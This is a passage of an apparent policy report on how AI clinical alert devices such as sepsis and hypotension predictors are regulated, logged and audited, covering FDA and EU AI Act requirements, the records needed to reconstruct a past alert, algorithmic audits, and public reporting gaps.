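FDA's rules for the device class it created for the Hypotension Prediction Index are somewhat more specific. *Medical Devices; Cardiovascular Devices; Classification of the Adjunctive Predictive Cardiovascular Indicator* (2022), an order in the Federal Register, requires labelling to give the key assumptions behind the calculation, the types of sensor data, guidance on interpretation, and how long before an event the warning comes. An anaesthetist can learn more from this labelling about how the index is calculated, but nothing about why a particular patient's score is 88.

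The order also covers data selection, for which Enevoldsen and Vistisen criticised the index. In the assessment it gives FDA, a manufacturer must fully describe and justify any selection criteria for its clinical data. The labelling rules require a summary of the validation results and the relevant patient characteristics, but don't mention selection criteria. A manufacturer could therefore tell FDA that it had left out stable patients with pressures between 65 and 75 without stating this on the label.

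The order doesn't require a comparison with a simple pressure alarm either, only an evaluation of how the output correlates with the predicted event.

Radiology triage software analyses scans and notifies a specialist of possible emergencies such as strokes. The definition of its device class (21 CFR 892.2080) restricts how it can explain an alert, because it excludes software that marks or highlights a location on the original image. A program that circled a suspected clot would fall outside the class, and its maker would have to seek authorisation by another route.

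The restriction on marking scans makes sense if the software only changes the order in which radiologists read them. The radiologist then reads the image without a circle showing her where to look, so her judgment is more independent. Holding back a factor list until the nurse has examined the patient follows similar reasoning. The drawback is that a radiologist who finds nothing can't see what the software reacted to, and neither can an auditor investigating why it keeps sending false alerts.

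### FDA's transparency principles and draft guidance

FDA has addressed transparency more broadly in nonbinding documents. In June 2024, it joined the Canadian and British regulators in publishing guiding principles for machine-learning devices. The principles describe transparency as clear communication of a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic. The qualifier "when available" allows for cases where a manufacturer can't explain how its model reached a result.

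FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices gives more detailed recommendations. The draft, dated 6 January 2025, covers the content of marketing submissions and the design, development, deployment and maintenance of devices (Morrison Foerster, 2025). In April 2026, MedTech Dive reported that FDA still planned to finalize it. The draft is on the "B-list" in FDA's plan for new guidance, the lower-priority of the agency's two lists. A manufacturer can follow the draft, but an auditor shouldn't cite it as a requirement.

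FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans that a manufacturer submits in advance so that it can later make the described software changes without a new application for each one. This makes records more important, because two alerts six months apart may come from different versions of a model, and a description of the current version may not explain the older alert.

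No special rules yet apply to explanations written by language models. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that the paper creates no new requirements, although FDA intends it as a step towards formal guidance.

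### Disclosure inside health-record software

Separately, the US health department's certification rules have since January 2025 required makers of certified health-record software, such as Epic, to give users access to "source attributes" for the predictive models they supply. These are standard facts about a model, including its purpose, inputs, training data, measured performance, and whether anyone has validated it externally.

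The rule depends on who supplies the software, not on whether the software is a device, so it can cover a sepsis model that never went through FDA. A company that sells a separate sepsis product but doesn't make certified record software has no duty of its own under the rule. The source attributes help a hospital compare the two kinds of product, because they can reveal care-process inputs such as the antibiotic orders in the early Epic model.

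Source attributes describe the model and are the same for every alert. They don't include the reasons for an individual patient's score, and the rule doesn't require a log of alerts. In December 2025 the department proposed removing the source-attribute requirements as part of a wider cut to its certification rules. Hospitals should check whether a final rule has adopted the proposal before they rely on a right to this information.

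### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules to systems it classes as high-risk. Software that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. This covers most AI alerts, because software that informs diagnosis or monitors vital signs normally needs such an assessment. This software falls under Annex I of the Act, while Annex III lists high-risk uses in areas such as employment and credit.

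| Article | Main requirement | Duty | Applies to most alert devices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can automatically record events | Keep records | Yes |
| 13 | Users can interpret the output and receive instructions | Explain the model in general | Yes |
| 14 | People can oversee the system and override it | Mainly explain the model in general | Yes |
| 86 | People can obtain an explanation of certain decisions about them | Explain an individual decision | Usually not |

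Article 12 goes further than FDA's special controls because it requires the device to be able to keep logs. The logs must help identify risks and support monitoring after sale. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, so a manufacturer of sepsis software must decide which events are relevant. Related articles require manufacturers and hospitals to keep the logs they control for at least six months. If a family complains after eight months, the hospital may have lawfully deleted the logs, unless another law requires longer storage.

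Under Article 13, the instructions must cover the device's accuracy, its limitations and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that explains its output. "Where applicable" suggests that a manufacturer must describe an explanation feature if the device has one, but doesn't have to build one. The article could be read more strictly, because it also requires enough transparency for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Staff arguably can't do that if most flags are false and the screen gives no reasons. But the article doesn't specify a factor list or any other format, and a manufacturer could reply that stating the PPV clearly is enough.

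Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and disregard it when necessary. It mentions interpretation tools, but only where these are available. EU legislators made awareness of automation bias a design requirement, whereas the FDA treats automation bias as a factor in deciding whether software is a device.

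Article 86 is the only one of the four that gives anyone a right to an explanation of an individual case. It covers decisions based on systems listed in Annex III, but most alert devices are high-risk through Annex I. Software for triaging emergency patients may be an exception, since Annex III lists it. Even there, the right belongs to the patient, not the nurse. The hospital has to explain the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, which is not the same as explaining what raised or lowered the score. The decision must also have a legal or similarly significant effect on the patient, so an alert that merely prompts an examination would probably not qualify.

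The 2026 Omnibus amended the Act to postpone the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products in Annex I. The later date applies to most alert devices. Emergency triage software may belong to both groups, so its maker would be wise to prepare for the earlier date. Devices already on sale when the requirements take effect don't have to meet them until their design changes significantly, so hospitals could still be using alerts without Article 12 logs well after August 2028.

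## Records needed to reconstruct an alert

Regulators largely leave manufacturers to decide what to log about each alert. An invented case shows what such a record should contain.

A woman is recovering on a surgical ward two days after a bowel operation. At 03:10 a sepsis device sends an alert about her. Nobody acts on it, and at 06:00 her blood pressure collapses. The hospital asks an investigator to find out whether the alert was usable and why nobody responded.

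| Record | Entry in this case | Question he can't answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input values as the model received them | Lactate 3.4, breathing rate 16, heart rate 118 | Did the model score her real condition or a faulty value? |
| Times of collection, result and visibility | Lactate: 01:40, 02:30 and 03:05 | Which step caused the delay? |
| Imputed values | Creatinine 70, carried forward from before the operation | How much of the score rested on estimates? |
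| Raw signal | Pulse trace from 03:00 to 03:10 | Was the heart rate real, or was the sensor loose? |
| Model and software version | Version 4.2 | Does a test run today test the same device? |
| Score and threshold | 64, with the threshold at 60 | Was the alert marginal, and did a change of setting delay it? |
| Explanation as displayed, with its method, baseline data and random seed | "Lactate, heart rate, temperature" | What did the screen tell staff, and did it match the model? |
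| Delivery, views and actions | Sent at 03:10, opened by a nurse at 03:25, no action entered | Did staff ignore the alert, or did it never reach them? |

### The record as it stood at 03:10

The patient's chart has changed by the time the investigator starts work. At 03:40 the nurse entered a breathing rate of 26 that she had counted at 02:15. At 04:20 the laboratory reported a creatinine of 165, a sign of failing kidneys, from the 01:40 blood sample. At 08:00 it corrected the lactate from 3.4 to 1.4 after finding a fault in its analyser.

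At 03:10 the screen did not show staff the breathing rate or the creatinine. The main reason listed for the alert was a lactate value that turned out to be wrong. If he reruns the model for 03:10 on the chart as it now stands, it may well produce an alert again, this time because of the breathing rate and the creatinine, and he would wrongly conclude that staff had ignored two alarming signs.

Yang and colleagues warn researchers testing a model not to substitute the final values in a database for the values visible earlier. They also ask for separate times of collection, result and availability. In this case, an investigator who had only the collection time would think the device took 90 minutes to react to the lactate. The laboratory took 50 of those minutes, the result took another 35 to reach the patient's record, and the device reacted five minutes later, so a faster model would have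 made almost no difference.

The threshold matters for a similar reason. Suppose the hospital had raised it from 50 to 60 in the spring to reduce false alerts, and the patient's score had passed 50 at 00:30. The old threshold would have alerted staff two hours and 40 minutes earlier, but an auditor couldn't tell this from a log that contains only "alert, 03:10".

Devices also need to log the delivery of an alert separately from the decision to send it. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two reports to the FDA that the WAVE Clinical Platform, software for remotely monitoring patients' waveforms and alarms, had failed to send emergency alerts to the intended recipients. A log of scores alone would have suggested that staff had received a warning.

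Hospitals can't expect nurses to collect all these records. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing the work, following the model of the meetings at which surgeons review deaths and complications without assigning blame. Frontline staff fill in 12 fields, including what the AI produced, what a safe output would have been and what harm could have followed. Investigators then add the model version, the origin of the data and the audit logs. The review classifies each event by its trigger, the mechanism that produced the risk, the effect on care and the corrective action.

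Mui and colleagues don't require the technical reconstruction. A review can finish without logs or a known version, although it should record the gap and, where relevant, treat it as a weakness the hospital must correct. This is practical, but a hospital might then assign a mechanism it can't establish, because a nurse's account can look the same whether staff overlooked the alert or it was not delivered. The evidence for the classification is also limited. Two reviewers agreed on all 20 classifications, but these came from five illustrative medication cases, and the reviewers' initials match those of two of the paper's authors.

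### Why a recomputed explanation may differ

If the device didn't store its factor list, the manufacturer can offer to recompute it, but the new list may differ from the one the nurse saw even when the inputs and the model are identical.

One possible cause is a change of baseline. In the earlier two-input example, the patient's score was 60%, and from a baseline of 10% her list was "heart rate +20, lactate +30". If the manufacturer later switches to a baseline typical of surgical patients, whose heart rate is often high, the starting point becomes 20%, heart rate contributes nothing and lactate contributes 40 points. Both lists are correct for their baselines, but only the first was on the screen that night.

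The random seed can also change the list. Suppose temperature really contributes 6.0 points and breathing rate 5.5, and sampling gives each estimate an independent standard error of 1 point. Two runs with different seeds would put the two factors in different orders about 46% of the time. If the screen has room for only one of them, it omits the other. Keeping the seed helps only if the software that turns it into random draws stays the same.

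The display also changes the list, such as by cutting it to three entries or replacing numbers with "high". The safest record is therefore a copy of what appeared on the screen, stored when it appeared. The investigator still needs the method, baseline and seed to check whether the software can reproduce that copy. An exact match shows only that the list was repeatable. To find out whether the list left out something important, he needs a working copy of the old version of the model, so that he can remove an unlisted input, such as a consultation order, and see whether the score drops below 60.

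### An alert that never came

Suppose the same patient collapses at 06:00 and the device has shown no alerts all night. The lack of alerts could have several causes, and a log of alerts isn't enough to tell them apart.

| Log entry for 03:10 | Likely cause of the silence |
|---|---|
| Score 57, threshold 60 | The model underrated her, or the threshold was too high |
| No score | Inputs were missing, the device abstained or the data feed failed |
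| Score 64, alert withheld | Somebody had paused alerts for this patient |
| Score 64, alert sent, no receipt | The message was lost on the way |

The investigator can tell these apart only if the device saves scores below the threshold, along with the inputs behind them. The investigator can then list the factors behind a score that never appeared on a screen and test what would have changed it. If a breathing rate of 26 instead of 16 lifts the score from 57 to 63, the nurse's late entry explains why no alert came at 03:10. The hospital might then buy monitors that send the breathing rate automatically instead of asking for a new model.

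He also needs the scores of patients who stayed well. A threshold of 55 would have caught this patient, but if 30 patients a month peak between 55 and 60 and only one of them has sepsis, it would also add 29 false alerts for each extra case it caught. A record limited to patients who came to harm would omit those false alerts, so the lower threshold would appear to have no downside.

Public figures can easily leave out predictions that don't trigger an alert, as those for the Bayesian Health device do. According to the clearance summary reproduced in Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* (2026), the study scored every prediction independently. The company reported PPV per flag but no matching figure for predictions below the threshold, because these produce no flag. The summary doesn't state whether the marketed device keeps the scores for these predictions.

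### From one alert to many

A safety committee can use the same records to look for faults that no single case reveals. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that assigns an 80% risk to each of 100 patients, of whom 30 have the disease. No individual result is clearly a malfunction, because some patients with an 80% risk will be well. The error is visible only across the whole group, where about 80 patients would have the disease if the assigned risk were accurate.

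The alert rate is the easiest figure to monitor because it doesn't require diagnoses. If alerts double the day after a software update, or stop on one ward, the committee can investigate that morning. PPV takes longer because somebody has to establish who had sepsis, and small numbers make it unstable. A ward with 40 alerts a month and a true PPV of 12% should average about five correct ones, but chance alone could easily produce anything from one to nine, so one month of low PPV is weak evidence of a fault.

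PPV also varies with how common sepsis is on each ward, even if the model works equally well on all of them. The committee should therefore also compare sensitivity by ward and patient group, which requires finding the cases the device missed. Checking the charts of unflagged patients at random is inefficient because few of them have sepsis. Starting with emergency transfers and new antibiotic orders would find more cases per chart, but would miss patients whom nobody recognised as septic.

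Changes in the factors behind alerts can point to a cause. If breathing rate is listed first in 10% of alerts in March and 35% in April, the hospital may have installed new monitors that count breaths differently, it may have had a wave of influenza, or the manufacturer may have changed the baseline. The committee needs the version history beside the chart to check for a baseline change.

Reasons for overriding alerts are useful too. Many dismissals marked "already treated" suggest that alerts come late, while many marked "reading wrong" suggest a faulty data feed. But these reasons are opinions, and a tired doctor may pick whichever is first in the menu. The committee should check a sample of dismissals against what happened to the patients.

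Bayesian Health's plan to track performance per encounter and per flag after sale covers part of this. The plan, as Innolitics reproduces it, also describes how the company will collect and analyse data and take corrective action if necessary. If performance declines, the company will look for what caused the difference between validation and real use and assess the effect on safety.

The public description gives no monitoring schedule, no level of decline that would trigger action and no method for deciding who had sepsis. The missing method matters most, because physicians reviewed charts for the validation study and doing that continuously would be expensive. A hospital with 2,000 encounters a month and a 3% sepsis prevalence would also have only about 60 septic encounters, so its monthly estimate of sensitivity would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Pooling hospitals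 would narrow the margin but could hide a failure at one of them. The description doesn't mention monitoring the factor lists.

### The medical algorithmic audit

Monitoring shows that performance has changed, but somebody still has to find out which patients the device fails and why. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, set out a procedure with five stages, adapted from an earlier framework for auditing AI in general:

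1. Scoping: define what the system is for and what effect it should have on care.
2. Mapping: trace the data and the clinical work around the system, and list what could go wrong.
3. Artifact collection: gather the model or access to it, descriptions of the data, and earlier evaluations.
4. Testing: study the errors, compare subgroups and try inputs designed to make the system fail.
5. Reflection: decide what to change, restrict or withdraw.

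In the mapping stage, auditors rank the risks by severity, likelihood and how easily staff would detect the failure. The resulting number helps them decide what to test first. It does not measure safety, and Liu and colleagues warn against setting an acceptable limit for it.

In one worked example, a system that detects hip fractures on X-rays had an overall error rate of 2.5%. The auditor examined the errors one by one and found that patients with abnormal bones or joints, for instance from Paget's disease, were over-represented. No existing label identified this group, so someone had to go back and label all such hips. The error rate among them was 50%. Similarly, an audit of a sepsis alert might find that it misses patients on drugs that slow the heart, a group that a routine comparison by age and sex would not isolate.

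In another of their examples, a model for detecting collapsed lungs had an AUROC of 0.94 on X-rays that showed a chest drain, which doctors insert to treat the condition, and 0.77 on those without one. The model had partly learned to recognise the treatment. Splitting cases by whether staff had already treated the patient revealed this without any explanation method.

Liu and colleagues count a correct output as an error if it clearly rests on flawed reasoning, because the same reasoning will probably fail later. The leading reason for the 03:10 alert was a laboratory fault, but the patient was deteriorating, so a committee that only compared alerts with outcomes would record the alert as a success.

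They treat explanations as a way to find suspicious patterns but consider them too weak to assess risk on their own. Two of the authors, Marzyeh Ghassemi and Lauren Oakden-Rayner, had already argued against relying on explanations of individual predictions.

The audit has limits. Subgroups are small, and an auditor who compares dozens of them will find some that look bad by chance, so any finding needs confirmation in a larger sample. Labels are hard to obtain in live use. Few hospitals have staff with both clinical and computing skills, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The hip example involves single images, whereas an alert device scores the same patient repeatedly while treatment changes her condition.

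The procedure lets hospitals act on the results by agreeing in advance on a minimum performance below which they will switch the device off. This avoids arguments about the standard after a bad result, when everyone has a stake in the answer.

### A proposal for the NHS

Two English clinical-safety standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, require a hazard log, which lists known dangers and their controls, and a safety case, which is the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standards don't define what evidence an AI system should contribute. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes adding explanations to these documents at five checkpoints: hazard identification, validation, clinical evaluation, risk control and surveillance after release.

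The paper illustrates this with a simulated sepsis model. SHAP values, combined over many patients, showed that the model relied heavily on age and white cell count and little on lactate and breathing rate. The safety team logged this as a hazard because the model might miss unusual cases. After the model was retrained with additional data, the SHAP values looked more balanced, and individual explanations matched what clinicians expected. Later audits would check for shifts in the leading inputs.

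The example documents a change well but doesn't show that the model became safer. A more balanced list is more plausible, but the paper doesn't report how many septic patients the model missed before and after retraining. Low reliance on lactate isn't necessarily a fault, since lactate also ranked low among the ImmunoScore's inputs. A safety officer who used this check alone could approve a model because its reasons had become more conventional.

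Gigiu partly anticipates the objection by describing explanations as "corroborative rather than conclusive", to be read alongside tests of performance and bias. Yet the paper also calls them core safety evidence. One independent researcher, a nurse, developed the framework, and it has had no live trial. It has the practical advantage of using documents the NHS already requires, but it would be stronger if the safety case also had to include a test of the explanations' faithfulness.

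### What outsiders can see

Patients, researchers and hospitals that haven't yet bought a device must rely largely on public documents. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) screened 1,105 FDA summaries of AI devices from 2021 to 2025 and analysed 519. It found evidence of traceability, such as version control or logging, in 43 (8.3%) and of explainability in 18 (3.5%). It excluded the other 586 summaries because they lacked relevant evidence, so the shares of all screened summaries would be about 4% and 2%.

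The study measured only what the summaries disclose, so a manufacturer with a missing entry may still keep logs. But the criteria were also generous, since a manufacturer could score for explainability by describing highlighted regions or a factor list, without evidence that these matched the model. The share of summaries that met the criterion did not exceed 5.5% in any year, and Salih and colleagues found no significant improvement over time in how many of their six principles the summaries covered.

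Basic facts are often missing too. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found no demographic description of the study population for 95.5% of devices and no assessment of bias for 91.3%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers 168 devices from 2024, and complete sensitivity and specificity were disclosed for fewer than one in five. The Bayesian Health summary is better than most because it gives counts per encounter and per flag.

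The FDA's adverse-event database, MAUDE, is the public source closest to an incident record. Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010–2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. More than 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five devices, mainly a system for identifying microbes and a blood-glucose meter. The small number of reports about the other devices doesn't show that they were safe, because nobody knows how often each device was used, and staff who stop looking at a useless alert have little reason to report it.

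The reports would rarely help anyone find the alert in question. The date of the event was missing from 32% of them and the location from all of them, though location was also missing from 90% of reports on medical devices generally. The report categories can also be misleading, since two reports were classified as deaths but neither account linked the death to the device.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined recalls, which affected 43 of 903 devices. Devices with problem reports coded "insufficient information" had about three times the rate of recall, but the interval ran from 0.90 to 12.87, so the link is uncertain. Even if the link is real, poor reports may not cause recalls, because problems with a device may lead to both. Ren and colleagues found FDA decision summaries, the kind of document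 that describes the ImmunoScore's factor list in detail, for only 46 devices.

Without better records, disputes about a device can stay unresolved. A February 2026 Reuters special report, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, covers lawsuits by two stroke victims who allege that AI in a surgical navigation system contributed to their injuries. The company that now owns the system replied that the FDA reports show only that the system was in use when the events occurred. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and FDA doesn't intend such reports to establish causes.

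### Secrecy, privacy, cost and surveillance

Manufacturers have a fair reason not to publish their models, but an investigator rarely needs the code. Liu and colleagues argue that auditors can get most of the benefit of access to it by submitting cases and receiving the outputs. For a past alert, the hospital could keep the inputs, the score and a record of the screen, while the manufacturer kept each old version usable. The investigator would submit the stored inputs from 03:10 and check that the model returned the same score, 64. A mismatch would show that the version, the settings or the stored inputs were wrong. Competitors could try to copy a model by sending it huge numbers of cases, but a limit on queries would reduce that risk without obstructing an inquiry into one patient.

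Devices that read health records produce too little data for storage cost to be a good reason not to keep it. A hospital with 500 patients scored every hour produces about 4.4 million scores a year. If each score has 115 inputs at 50 bytes each, including the times, the total is roughly 25 gigabytes. Raw signals take far more space. One ECG lead, sampled 250 times a second at two bytes a sample, would take about 8 terabytes a year for the same patients, and an EEG has many channels. A hospital could overwrite old signals after a few days unless an alert, a cardiac arrest or an emergency transfer occurs. Saving signals after an arrest, even if there was no alert, would preserve the evidence for cases the device missed.

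Privacy is a stronger reason to limit these records, because a full alert record duplicates much of a patient's chart, even for patients who were never at risk. Storing links to chart entries instead of copies would reduce the duplication, but the alert can then be reconstructed only if the record system keeps the original values after corrections. Deleting records early protects patients from leaks but can destroy evidence, so a hospital could keep full records for a limited period and extend it for any patient who was harmed.

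Hospitals that log who opened an alert are also monitoring their staff. A nurse who knows that the system times her reading may leave an alert open while she does something else, or click "reviewed" to protect herself, and either would make the data unreliable. It would help to use job roles in monthly statistics and names only in incident reviews, although a hospital can't promise that a court will never ask for the names. Yet the nurse on the surgical ward may need the log more than anyone. If it shows that she opened the alert at 03:25 and called a doctor whose phone was off, she can prove that she didn't ignore the warning.
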